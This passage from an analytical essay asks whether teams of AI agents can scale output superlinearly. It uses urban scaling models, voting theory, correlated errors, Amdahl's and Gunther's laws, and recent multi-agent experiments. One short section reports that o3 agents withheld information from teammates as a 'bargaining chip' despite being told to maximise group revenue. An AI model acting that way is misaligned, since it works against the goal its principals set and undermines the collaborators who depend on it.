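But the evidence that distant ties are worth more is weak. Arbesman's indirect estimate of λ is close to zero, which would mean the rising number of contacts explains the whole effect.

### The geometry of streets and buildings

*How the geometry of cities explains urban scaling laws* (Molinero and Thurner, 2019) derives the exponent from the shape of cities, using fractal dimensions. A fractal dimension describes how fast the amount of something grows with the size of the region that contains it. If the side of a square doubles, the length of a straight road across it doubles (dimension 1) and its area quadruples (dimension 2). Street networks usually have a dimension between 1 and 2. The population has a higher dimension than the streets because people also live above one another.

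Total street length grows as N raised to the ratio of the two dimensions, which is about 0.86 across 1,000 British cities. The ground that people occupy grows at the same rate, so the number of people at each location grows as N^(1 − 0.86), or N^0.14. Molinero and Thurner assume that people can interact with everyone at their own location and no one elsewhere. Contacts per person then grow as N^0.14 and total output as N^1.14.

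This model has the advantage that researchers can measure both dimensions from maps and building data. It also predicts that building heights grow as N^0.14. In Britain, heights hardly rise with population in cities below 100,000 people and grow with an exponent of about 0.10 in larger ones. But the model counts the people who could meet at a location, and people who share a street do not necessarily collaborate. Molinero and Thurner present British GDP data as consistent with their exponent, but Arcaute and colleagues found that income in England and Wales grows only in proportion to population.

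### Agents have no travel costs but a limited capacity to read

Some of these premises hold for AI agents. Any agent can in principle message any other equally easily, so agents can mix more fully than the residents of any city. But agents have no equivalent of a city's geometry, or of the way density makes contact easier. A pedestrian on a crowded street passes more people with no extra effort, while an agent that receives twice as many messages of the same length has to read twice as many tokens.

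Burgess considers what happens to Bettencourt's model when people exchange messages instead of travelling. He assumes that they absorb information at a constant rate, whatever the size of the community, and finds that superlinear growth disappears. In Bettencourt's derivation, the rising cost of crossing the city is what forces people to live more densely. If the cost of a contact doesn't depend on size, then N/A stays constant, street area grows in step with N, and output is linear. (Burgess prints a final exponent of 1/2, but his preceding expression reduces to 1 when every member is connected.)

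The contact model leads to a similar limit for agents, though this is an inference from the model, not a published result. Suppose that each agent can read 200,000 tokens in a round of work, and that a useful report from another agent takes 1,000 tokens. Each agent can then read at most 200 reports per round, so k is N − 1 in groups of up to 201 agents and stays at 200 in larger groups.

| Agents (N) | Reports each agent reads (k) | Total reports read (N × k) | Increase from the row above |
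|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90 | |
| 100 | 99 | 9,900 | × 110 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | × 20 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2,000,000 | × 10 |

If g is constant, the number of contacts can make output grow at most linearly with N once agents have used up their reading budgets. An experiment with ten or twenty agents could show contacts growing almost as N², but that growth would not continue to 10,000 agents.

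Shorter messages only delay the limit. If agents cut their reports to 100 tokens, each can read 2,000 of them, but some content is lost and reports can't shrink indefinitely. A larger reading budget also raises k, but it uses more tokens. If output is proportional to the number of reports read, and every report is the same length, output per token stays constant however much the agents read. Reading also leaves fewer tokens for the work itself.

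An exception is a group that adds contacts as slowly as a city does. If k starts at 9 for ten agents and grows as N^(1/6), it does not reach 200 until the group has more than a billion members. Output could scale superlinearly over that range, but only because agents in smaller groups leave most of their reading capacity unused. If each report is worth reading, a group whose agents use their full reading capacity from the start produces more at every size below a billion, even though its exponent falls to 1 much sooner.

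Models of cities contain a similar result. Ribeiro and Rybski describe a version of a model by Yakubo and colleagues in which the average number of contacts per person stays constant as the city grows. Output then grows in proportion to population, unless the value of a contact depends on the distance between the two people.

The available experiments also suggest that more communication does not always produce more work. Li finds that when all agents run on the same model, token use grows with the square of the number of agents, while performance rises to a peak and then declines. On logical reasoning tasks, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B fell by 27% as the number of agents rose from one to eight, which Li attributes to redundant information and inconsistent reasoning. Zarov and colleagues report that in Avalon-M1, public communication grew superlinearly with the number of specialists, while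 code output grew sublinearly. Designers can reduce the amount agents have to read by having each agent hear from only a few others, but this also keeps k low.

### What could still make returns superlinear

When each agent has a fixed number of contacts, k, output per agent can rise only if each contact becomes more valuable as the group grows, or if the gain comes from something other than the number of contacts.

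A shared archive could make contacts more valuable. Suppose agents record their methods in a common file, and each agent reads only the best entry. Each agent's reading stays the same as the group grows, but the best of 10,000 methods is likely to be better than the best of 100. Every agent can then use that method, so one discovery raises the output of the whole group. Burgess makes a related point about computing, where storing copies of results locally makes overhead grow as N instead of N².

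The size of the gain depends on how much the methods vary. Ribeiro and Rybski give a formula for the largest of N independent values from a log-normal distribution, in which most values are modest and a few are very high. The largest value grows roughly as e^(σ√(2 ln N)), where σ measures the spread. If σ is 1, the best method among 10,000 agents is about 3.5 times as productive as the best among 100. If every agent adopts the best method, going from 100 to 10,000 agents raises total output about 350-fold, which means output grows as the number of agents to the power 1.27. Between 10,000 agents and a million, the exponent falls to 1.21. Copies of one model may well propose similar methods, which would make σ smaller. If σ is only 0.2, the exponent between 100 and 10,000 agents is 1.05.

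These figures assume that agents can identify the best entry and that it helps with work still to be done. A faster way to run experiments helps with later work, but a finished proof may not, because 10,000 copies of it are no more useful than one. Keeping the archive accurate also takes work, and Burgess notes that the work needed to keep many copies of data consistent typically grows as N².

Specialisation could raise output per agent by giving agents access to skills they lack. Ribeiro and Rybski describe a model by Gomez-Lievano and colleagues in which an activity requires M different skills or other factors. A person needs outside help with each factor with probability q, and the city can supply it with probability z. If z rises with the logarithm of population N, as z = a + b ln N, output follows a power law with exponent β = 1 + Mbq. An activity that requires ten factors, with q at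 0.5 and b at 0.03, would have an exponent of 1.15. More complex activities would have higher exponents because they require more factors that a person might lack. But z is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so the gain ends once the city can supply every factor.

Agents have difficulty gaining from contact because copies of one model usually share the same gaps in skill. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) derives upper limits on the information a group can gain, and these limits depend on how diverse its agents are. Copies can still come to differ through what they read, so an agent that has spent hours on one part of a program knows things a fresh copy does not. This specialisation can raise output per agent as long as a larger group adds knowledge the work still needs. Agents also need a way to find the right specialist, such as a directory,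 without reading everyone's reports.

Some work is too large for one agent's context, the text it can take into account at once. Suppose a program fills a million tokens and each agent can hold 200,000. One agent has to keep dropping parts of the program and rereading them. Five agents can hold a part each, and if the parts are fairly independent, they may do more than five times the work because none of them has to reread anything. Adding a sixth agent saves no further rereading. Burgess reports that engineers have measured a comparable effect, superlinear speed-ups, in computing clusters, and he suggests that better use of idle capacity could explain it. He adds that such a gain cannot last, because the spare capacity eventually fills up.

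Finally, a task may be impossible below a minimum team size. For example, four agents might complete one unit of work in a day because they cannot cover all the roles in a project, while five can cover them and complete 20. The formula for two observations gives an exponent of 13.4 from four to five agents. But if the group then grows to 50, the simplest arrangement is ten teams of five, which produce 200 units, so the exponent from 5 to 50 agents is 1.

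This group gains once, at one size, while a scaling law describes the same proportional gain at every doubling. An exponent fitted across the jump depends mostly on which sizes the experimenter tested, and it would greatly overstate the output of a larger group. Thresholds could produce a lasting superlinear trend only if larger groups kept becoming able to do new tasks, and if a task that needs twice as many agents were usually worth more than twice as much. The exponent would then depend on which tasks are available, and researchers would have to test many group sizes to distinguish a series of thresholds from a single one.

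## Many agents that do not communicate

The simplest way to use more agents is to give them all the same problem and let each work alone. If one success is enough and someone can recognise it, the group fails only when every agent fails. Suppose each agent succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all N fail is (1−p)^N, so the group's probability of success is:

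P = 1 − (1−p)^N

With p = 0.05, the figures are:

| Agents | Chance of success | Chance divided by agents | Gain from one more agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.0 points | 4.8 points |
| 10 | 40% | 4.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 20 | 64% | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 99% | 1.0 point | 0.03 points |

An extra agent makes a difference only if all the others fail, which becomes less likely as the group grows. Returns are therefore sublinear, with an exponent of 0.90 between one agent and ten and 0.27 between 20 and 100. Returns can't be superlinear for any value of p, each agent's chance of success, because the group's chance, P, never exceeds N × p. They are close to linear when success is very rare. For example, if each agent has a one-in-a-million chance, a thousand agents have almost a thousand times that chance.

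Real problems differ in difficulty, which makes returns fall faster. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) ran a coding agent up to 250 times on each of several real software issues and checked the results with each project's own tests. One attempt solved 15.9% of the issues and 250 attempts solved 56%, an exponent of 0.23. If every issue had had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, 20 attempts would have solved 97% of them. But some issues were easy for the model and others almost impossible, so the attempts tended to fail on the same ones. Gemma-2B, a much weaker model, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, an exponent of 0.64. This is closer to linear because one attempt so rarely succeeded.

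Sublinear returns can still be good value. In the same study, five attempts per issue by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the software issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue by GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39.

### Choosing an answer without a checker

A correct answer is useful only if someone can pick it out. Program tests and proof checkers do this automatically, though not perfectly. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the software issues had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution. Many other questions have no automatic check. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of problems with 100 attempts and for 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick the correct answers by majority vote and with a second model trained to score solutions. With the method that improved most over the same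 range, the share of problems answered correctly rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

The case for voting rests on a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet. If voters on a yes-or-no question are each right more than half the time, and their errors are independent, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters and about 98% of the time with 101.

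Early experiments with language models seemed to support this. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *More Agents Is All You Need*, put each question to a model up to 40 times and took the most common answer. Each of their "agents" was a single query, with no loop or tools. On grade-school mathematics, Llama2-13B's accuracy rose from 35% to 59%, above the 54% that the much larger Llama2-70B scored with one answer. They concluded that performance scales with the number of agents. But 40 times as many queries gave only 1.7 times as many correct answers, and later work found that such gains level off and can reverse.

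### Why correlated errors limit a vote

Condorcet's theorem fails for copies of one model because their errors are correlated. The correlation ρ is 0 if one agent's mistakes give no information about another's, and 1 if all agents are right and wrong on the same questions. With independent voters, the share of correct votes has a variance of p(1−p)/N. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (N−1)ρ, so the group's votes are only as steady as those of a smaller independent group. The size of that smaller group is the effective team size:

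N_eff = N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

Ten agents with a correlation of 0.2 count as 10/2.8, or about 3.6, independent agents. As N grows, N_eff approaches 1/ρ, so agents with this correlation never count as more than five independent agents, however many there are.

| Correlation ρ | N_eff of 10 agents | N_eff of 100 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
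| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Agents that never communicate can still be correlated because some questions are more likely to be answered correctly than others, as Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) explain in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*. Repeated answers to one question are independent, but the chance of a correct answer varies from question to question. For copies of one model, the correlation ρ equals the variance of that chance across questions, divided by p(1−p), where p is the average chance.

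Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and 45% of the time on the other half. One answer per question scores 57.5%. Taking the majority of 11 answers scores 64%, because accuracy rises more on the easier half than it falls on the harder half. With 101 answers the score drops back to 58%, and with unlimited answers it is 50%, because the majority is always right on the easier half and always wrong on the harder one. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) reports this rise and fall in experiments and attributes it to the mix of easy and hard questions.

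In this example ρ is only 0.06 and the effective team size could reach about 16, yet a vote among many agents does worse than a single answer. Effective team size describes how steady a vote is, not how accurate it is. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that with very many voters, the error rate of a majority vote equals the share of cases in which a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If there are no such cases, accuracy still approaches 100% as voters are added, but correlation makes it rise more slowly.

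Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 open models on five sets of questions, with up to 30 agents. On grade-school mathematics, the share of problems that at least one agent solved rose from 34% with one agent to 54% with 30, but increasing the number of voters from two to 30 raised the vote's accuracy by 0.3 points. They prompted the models to answer before reasoning, which lowers accuracy and probably makes voting look less useful than it is. Two models that reason first regardless of the prompt gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from voting. Making the models' output more random did not help, because the extra variety was in the wrong answers.

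Averaging numerical estimates has the same problem. When the models estimated quantities that people can only roughly guess, about 87% of the squared error came from biases that a model repeated in every attempt. Averaging cannot remove such a bias, and it reduced the typical error by only about 6%.

Voting has also produced poor results on tasks that take many steps. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) tested a web-browsing agent that proposed several next actions at every step and carried out the most common one. On one benchmark, 10 proposals raised the success rate from 38.8% to 43.2%, and 20 did no better. On another, the success rate fell from 22.6% with one proposal to 15.1% with 20, probably because different wordings of the same action split the vote.

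### The Ringelmann law for teams of agents

A fixed ρ gives a fixed limit, but correlation could fall as a team grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna allow for this in the *Ringelmann Effect* paper by modelling correlation as c × N^(−γ). (The paper writes β for γ.) Substituting this into the formula for effective team size gives their two-parameter law:

N_eff = N / (1 + c(N−1)N^(−γ))

If γ is 0, correlation stays the same at every size and N_eff can't exceed 1/c. If γ is between 0 and 1, N_eff keeps growing, roughly as N^γ/c. It grows in proportion to N only if γ is at least 1.

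Their main experiments used teams of up to 30 agents running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They repeated these experiments with Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, and ran smaller tests with a larger Qwen model, a Qwen model that reasons at length, and Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. The tasks were difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU-Hard), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and word problems with numerical answers (GSM-Hard). Each agent first answered alone and then revised its answer twice. When revising, it saw the other agents' answers in the debate condition, only its own in the self-correction condition, and answers to unrelated questions in the placebo condition.

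The paper counts effective agents in two ways. The first measures how varied the answers are, using their entropy, so 30 agents with 30 different answers count as 30. The second measures whether the agents are right and wrong on the same questions. The two counts differ on problems with numerical answers. If ten agents give ten different wrong numbers, their answers are as varied as they can be, but all ten are wrong on the same question.

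| Task | Condition | c (answers) | γ (answers) | N_eff of 30 agents, by answers | N_eff of 30 agents, by correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | Debate | 0.85 | 0.00 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| MMLU-Hard | Self-correction | 0.84 | 0.01 | 1.21 | 1.14 |
| MMLU-Hard | Placebo | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.37 | 1.25 |
| GPQA | Debate | 0.81 | 0.00 | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| GPQA | Self-correction | 0.78 | 0.01 | 1.29 | 1.20 |
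| GPQA | Placebo | 0.53 | 0.00 | 1.76 | 1.49 |
| GSM-Hard | Debate | 0.57 | 0.01 | 1.79 | 1.10 |
| GSM-Hard | Self-correction | 0.34 | 0.25 | 6.10 | 1.43 |
| GSM-Hard | Placebo | 0.33 | 0.27 | 6.44 | 1.39 |

The table covers Qwen2.5-7B, and the last column follows from the correlations that Bertalanič and Fortuna report. Measured by correctness, 30 agents never count as more than 1.5 independent ones. The variety of answers keeps growing only on GSM-Hard, and only when agents don't see one another's answers. The agents' first answers, before any revision, show the same pattern, with fits of c = 0.93 and γ = 0 on MMLU-Hard and c = 0.43 and γ = 0.25 on GSM-Hard. On GSM-Hard, the vote's accuracy stayed flat from two agents to 30 even though the answers became more varied.

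Revising raised accuracy on GSM-Hard from 10% for a single first answer to 28% with self-correction and 26% with debate. Agents gained as much without seeing the others' answers, so the improvement seems to come from reconsidering the problem.

Most changes to the set-up left the ceiling unchanged or lowered it. Larger and better models were more alike, and in debate the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had a c of 0.96 on MMLU-Hard, which allows at most 1.04 effective agents. Other ways of counting votes, such as weighting them by confidence, changed accuracy by 1.3 points or less on average. Only mixing model families raised the ceiling on all three tasks. Debating teams with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents had a fitted ceiling of 1.86 instead of 1.18 on MMLU-Hard, 2.85 instead of 1.74 on GSM-Hard, and 1.80 instead of 1.24 on GPQA. These fits are rough, and mixed teams of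 30 actually reached 1.34, 2.25 and 1.27, so the benefit at that size was smaller than the ceilings suggest.

The law predicts well when all the agents in a team use the same model. With parameters fitted to teams of two, three and five, it predicted the effective size of teams of up to 30 with average errors of 5% to 12%. But these agents had no tools or separate roles and answered only short questions, so the results don't show how a group would do on a long project that its members can divide up.

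### How alike agents are

Agents also behave alike in open-ended work, where they have far more options than four multiple-choice answers. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several cases. When 30 agents built on one model started work on a computer game at the same moment, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) called "mvp-game-loop". So two agents picked at random would have shared a branch name at least 35% of the time, although they could have chosen almost any name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another group, asked to build something impressive, over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

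Anthropic points out that when agents share a model, surrounding software and context, a bad decision made by one is likely to be made by many. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* finds that only diversity among correct lines of reasoning reliably improves results.

Using different models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models agree more. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models were each right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of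 the time, but it was right 83% of the time. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), the stock-trading calls of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek were even more alike, and the three models together were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters.

A vote among different models can also be less accurate than the best of them, because weaker models outvote stronger ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič found the same pattern on questions with a right answer, where their best five-model team scored 83.2% and its strongest member scored 86.8%. But on numerical estimates, a team of five small models from different developers had a smaller error than any of its members, because their biases partly cancelled out.

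Mixing models works better when the other models only help choose an answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) took 12 answers per problem from one strong model and used agreement among different models to select one. On one benchmark this scored 56.7%, against 36.7% for a vote among the strong model's own answers. On a mathematics competition it selected a correct answer whenever the 12 included one. But even perfect selection succeeds only when at least one answer is correct, and the chance of that still grows sublinearly with the number of answers.

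## Sequential work and the cost of coordination

Agents can also divide a job instead of each attempting all of it. This avoids duplicate work, but some steps have to wait for others, and the finished parts have to fit together. Computer engineers faced both problems when they began to split programs across many processors, and their formulas predict much of what happens in teams of agents.

### Amdahl's law

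In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that the indivisible part of a job limits the gain from extra processors. Let p be the share of the work that several agents can do at the same time (in the previous section p was a probability). If one agent needs an hour for the job, N agents still need 1 − p hours for the sequential part, plus p/N hours for the rest. This gives:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

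| Share of parallel work (p) | 2 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

When p is 0.9, five agents work 3.6 times as fast as one, and adding more agents can't raise the speedup above 10 times. The scaling exponent is 0.79 between one and five agents, and 0.31 between five and 100.

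A larger group can take on a larger job. John Gustafson, another computer scientist, pointed out in 1988 that if only the parallel part of the job grows, N agents do (1 − p) + pN times as much work as one agent in the same time. With p at 0.9, a hundred agents would do about 90 times as much. Output would then grow almost in proportion to the number of agents, but never faster.

### When extra members reduce total output

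Neither formula includes the cost of communication. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, adds it in a formula called the Universal Scalability Law:

C = N / (1 + σ(N−1) + κN(N−1))

C is the group's total throughput divided by that of one member. σ is the sequential share of the work, which is 1 − p in Amdahl's notation, and κ is the extra work needed to keep each pair of members consistent. If κ is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. If κ is above zero, throughput peaks when N equals √((1−σ)/κ), and every member added after that lowers it.

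The table shows the effect of a small κ when σ is 0.1:

| Agents | Throughput with κ = 0 | Throughput with κ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.9 |

With κ at 0.01, a hundred agents get less done than one. Better communication lowers κ, but the number of agents at which output peaks rises slowly because it varies with the inverse square root of κ. Cutting κ to a hundredth of its value moves the peak from about 9 agents to about 95.

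Gunther derives the formula from a queue in which machines break down and wait for one repairman. Waiting in line produces the σ term, and the κ term appears if each repair also takes longer when more machines are waiting. The formula gives the throughput when all the machines break down at once, so a group whose members need attention at different times can do better. Gunther compares the pairwise κ term to software engineer Frederick Brooks's remark that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

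The size of κ depends mostly on how much the members have to agree on. *Hadoop Superlinear Scalability* (Gunther, Puglia and Tomasette) fits the law to several widely used programs. Varnish, which speeds up websites, had a κ of zero and scaled almost linearly up to 400 processes. The throughput of Memcached, which keeps data in memory, peaked at about six threads, then at around 50 after engineers rewrote part of the program. In ZooKeeper, where servers must exchange votes before they act, κ was 0.16 and throughput fell with every server added.

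Some engineers objected that they had measured superlinear speed-ups, which the law seemed to forbid. Gunther and colleagues reproduced the effect by sorting 100 gigabytes of data on clusters of rented machines. The fit gave a negative σ, as if sharing the work created extra capacity, and the fitted curve stayed above linear growth until the cluster had about 99 machines. They traced the effect to the one-machine run used as the baseline. Each machine had only one disk, which could not keep up when one machine did the whole job, so some writes failed and the machine had to repeat them. On machines with four disks, the superlinear speed-up disappeared.

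In the same way, if a single agent's job overflows its context, giving that agent better memory would remove some of a team's superlinear gain. Burgess adds that Gunther's formula can't produce the steady exponents found in cities. A negative σ only approximates superlinear growth, and only over a limited range.

### Coding teams of one to five agents

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of coding agents. Each team had to write 20 short Python functions that together made up a mathematics library, an analysis of sales data or a program for drawing graphics. The researchers varied how many of the functions formed a chain in which each function depended on the one before it. The chain had two functions in the highly parallel version (p = 0.9), ten in the mixed version (p = 0.5) and 16 in the highly serial version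 (p = 0.2). All the agents in a team ran on the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

In the first experiment, a program assigned the functions in advance and gave each chain to one agent, so the agents had little to coordinate. The speed-ups followed the order that Amdahl's law predicts, with almost no gain on the highly serial tasks. Even on the highly parallel tasks, the typical speed-up was only about 2.2, while the law allows up to 1.8 for two agents and 3.6 for five. GPT-5.2 and Gemini accounted for most of the shortfall, and Claude's teams were not significantly below the limit.

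Amdahl's law also understates the speed-up possible on this task, because it assumes that all other work stops while the sequential part runs. Here the other agents could write independent functions while one worked through the chain. If every function took equally long, two agents could finish the mixed version twice as fast as one, compared with the formula's maximum of 1.33 times. Five agents could finish the highly parallel version five times as fast. So the teams lost more time than the comparison with Amdahl's law suggests.

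The second experiment let agents choose their own tasks and message one another. The median speed-up was 0.88, against 1.36 for teams with assigned tasks, so the typical self-organised team took longer than a single agent. Agents edited the same file at the same time, rewrote files teammates had finished, and tried to write functions that depended on others not yet written. In one team all three agents claimed the first task, and one planned to round numbers to two decimal places while another planned to round to three. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. But self-organised teams coped better with slow members, because a free agent could pick up unfinished work.

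These figures probably overstate how well the self-organised teams did. When a team did not finish, Mieczkowski and colleagues reran it up to twice, and they left out teams that still failed. Self-organised GPT-5.2 teams needed 60 reruns, while teams with assigned tasks needed none.

Waiting agents also kept using tokens. In one Gemini run, 45% of the replies contributed nothing to the task, and several only congratulated the teammate who was still working. On the highly serial tasks, teams with assigned work used on average 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent and finished 1.13 times as fast.

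*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) measured the tokens used by teams of 1 to 32 agents building eight kinds of web application. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose, so beyond that size total token use grew faster than the number of agents. Wu and colleagues treat eight as the efficient size, but total use rose throughout, and a single agent used the fewest tokens to build any one application. Larger teams might still be worth the money if they built better applications or finished sooner, but this comparison covers only tokens.

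### Discussion among copies of one model

Discussion adds coordination overhead even when agents don't edit a shared file. Li studied this overhead with a deliberately simple system called SIMAS, in which one to eight copies of a model speak in turn. Each copy has its own personality, beliefs and area of expertise, and reads everything the others have written so far. After three rounds, the first copy gives the group's answer. The main tests used multiple-choice questions in six subjects, with a small and a large model from each of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, all released in 2024.

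The small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, did worse as the group grew. The large ones, with 70 or 72 billion, usually improved at first and then declined. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* found a similar threshold in systems of up to seven agents working at a command line, where extra agents helped only if the underlying model was capable enough. In every design, those systems consistently solved fewer than half of the tasks they solved at least once.

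In Li's experiments, the best group size varied with both the subject and the model. Accuracy fell steeply after the peak in algebra and formal logic, where one wrong step invalidates everything that follows. In philosophy, Llama's accuracy dipped in mid-sized groups and partly recovered with eight agents, but Qwen showed no such recovery. Based on the transcripts, Li attributes Llama's recovery to so many copies repeating the standard answer that they outweighed the mistaken ones. The task also matters for agents with tools. Kim and colleagues found that groups beat a single agent by 57% to 81% on financial analysis, while agents that never communicated did 35% worse than a single agent on web research.

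A bigger group also produces a longer transcript, and models can lose track of long texts. To separate this effect from coordination overhead, Li padded the transcripts with neutral filler so that their total length was the same for every group size. If length alone caused the decline, accuracy should then have been the same for every group size too. Qwen's accuracy in algebra still rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, and fell back to 65% with eight. Li concludes that coordination overhead causes the decline.

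The padding test is good evidence that length isn't the only cause, but it was small. Groups of each size answered 17 questions three times, so the fall from 73% to 65% amounts to four answers out of 51. Filler is also probably easier to ignore than conflicting arguments from seven other agents. Li repeated the experiment with Llama in AutoGen, a framework that lets agents speak in any order, and accuracy in algebra dropped from 75% with five agents to 50% with six. One extra agent seems unlikely to add so much overhead, so chance may well explain part of the drop.

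Discussion did not reliably beat one model working alone. A single copy reasoning step by step matched or beat the best SIMAS group in algebra and did far better on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Li attributes this to discussion breaking up a line of reasoning, since each agent has to continue an argument that another began.

### From 10 to 20 agents when help is free

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed most of the usual reasons for coordination to fail. Each agent holds some of 100 pieces of information and always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. Agents can send any number of requests and replies without penalty, and a sender keeps its own copy of whatever it shares. Every agent is told to maximise the whole group's revenue. When every agent always asks, shares and submits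 promptly, ten agents complete 204 tasks over 20 rounds, and 20 agents complete 400.

The table gives the average number of tasks that groups of each model completed, with the exponent calculated from the two group sizes:

| Model | 10 agents | 20 agents | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 293 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 204 | 0.63 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 187 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 82 | −0.05 |
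| GPT-5-mini | 75 | 121 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 108 | 0.80 |
| o3 | 34 | 73 | 1.09 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 27 | 1.19 |
| Perfect play | 204 | 400 | 0.97 |

Most models completed more tasks in total but fewer per agent. DeepSeek-R1 gained nothing from ten more agents, although its averages are uncertain by more than 30 tasks in either direction.

Two exponents are above 1, and they belong to the two weakest groups, o3 and GPT-4.1-mini. Even with 20 agents, o3 completed only 18% as many tasks as perfect play, and GPT-4.1-mini completed 7%. Their high exponents may only reflect a very low starting point. Both margins of error also include 1, the exponent at which doubling the agents exactly doubles the output.

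Yadav and colleagues compare two different measures when they describe a much sharper loss of efficiency, for example from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first figure is the share of ready tasks that agents submitted, and the second is completed tasks as a share of roughly what perfect play achieves. Ten Gemini agents scored 80.5% on the second measure, so the real decline was about seven points.

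To find out why groups fell short, the researchers ran ten agents and automated one side of the exchange at a time. o3 reached 95% of perfect play when the system answered every request automatically, but 15% when the system made the requests and o3 had to answer them. So o3 could do the tasks but often failed to share what it knew. In its private notes, o3 described information as a "bargaining chip", although nothing in the environment rewards bargaining. A bonus for sharing, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's output. Explicit instructions on when to ask, share and submit doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Both remedies are simple, which suggests that some coordination losses come from how models behave and not from the size of the group.

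### Building a game with up to 80 agents

Anthropic gave much larger groups a project whose parts depend on one another. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository. To change the game, an agent opened a pull request, a proposed set of edits that becomes part of the game once someone merges it.

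Larger groups of agents merged a smaller share of their pull requests, and the share fell steeply for the two oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests and merged few of them. Many of the edits conflicted, and the agents abandoned them.

Newer models merged most of their work, but in different ways. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview largely avoided conflicts by not working together, and the typical agent wrote nearly all of the code in its own files. This keeps κ in Gunther's law low, but it also removes most of the contact that might have made the group more productive. Only Sonnet 5 merged a high share of its work while its agents also edited one another's files. Assigning roles to agents, or appointing one of them as CEO, made little difference.

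Output can grow even as the share of work that gets merged falls. If 80 agents opened eight times as many pull requests as ten and merged half as large a share, they would still merge four times as much code, which corresponds to a scaling exponent of 0.67. Merged code also doesn't measure the value of the result. Every group's game was bad, with a confusing interface and a pace that no human player could follow, so the experiment shows how well agents combined their edits but not how much a larger group achieved.

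### Facts spread across a group

Groups can also lose information when they coordinate. Anthropic tested this with a "hidden profile", a problem psychologists use to study human groups. Four agents choose between two options, such as job candidates or properties. The facts given to all four favour the worse option, but each agent also has facts that the others lack, and these together favour the better one. The agents discuss the choice and then vote.

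In groups of Mythos 5 agents, a majority chose the better option about 85% of the time. In groups of the other Claude models, this happened only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly in nearly every case, so the problem itself was easy. Human groups fail in the same way. They tend to decide based on what everyone already knows, and a member with a decisive fact either never mentions it or doesn't argue for it once the others agree.

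Splitting the facts among four agents therefore made an easy decision hard. A designer has no reason to divide facts that fit in one agent's context, and has to expect some loss if they don't fit. The loss here was about 15 percentage points with Mythos 5 and more than 60 with every other model.

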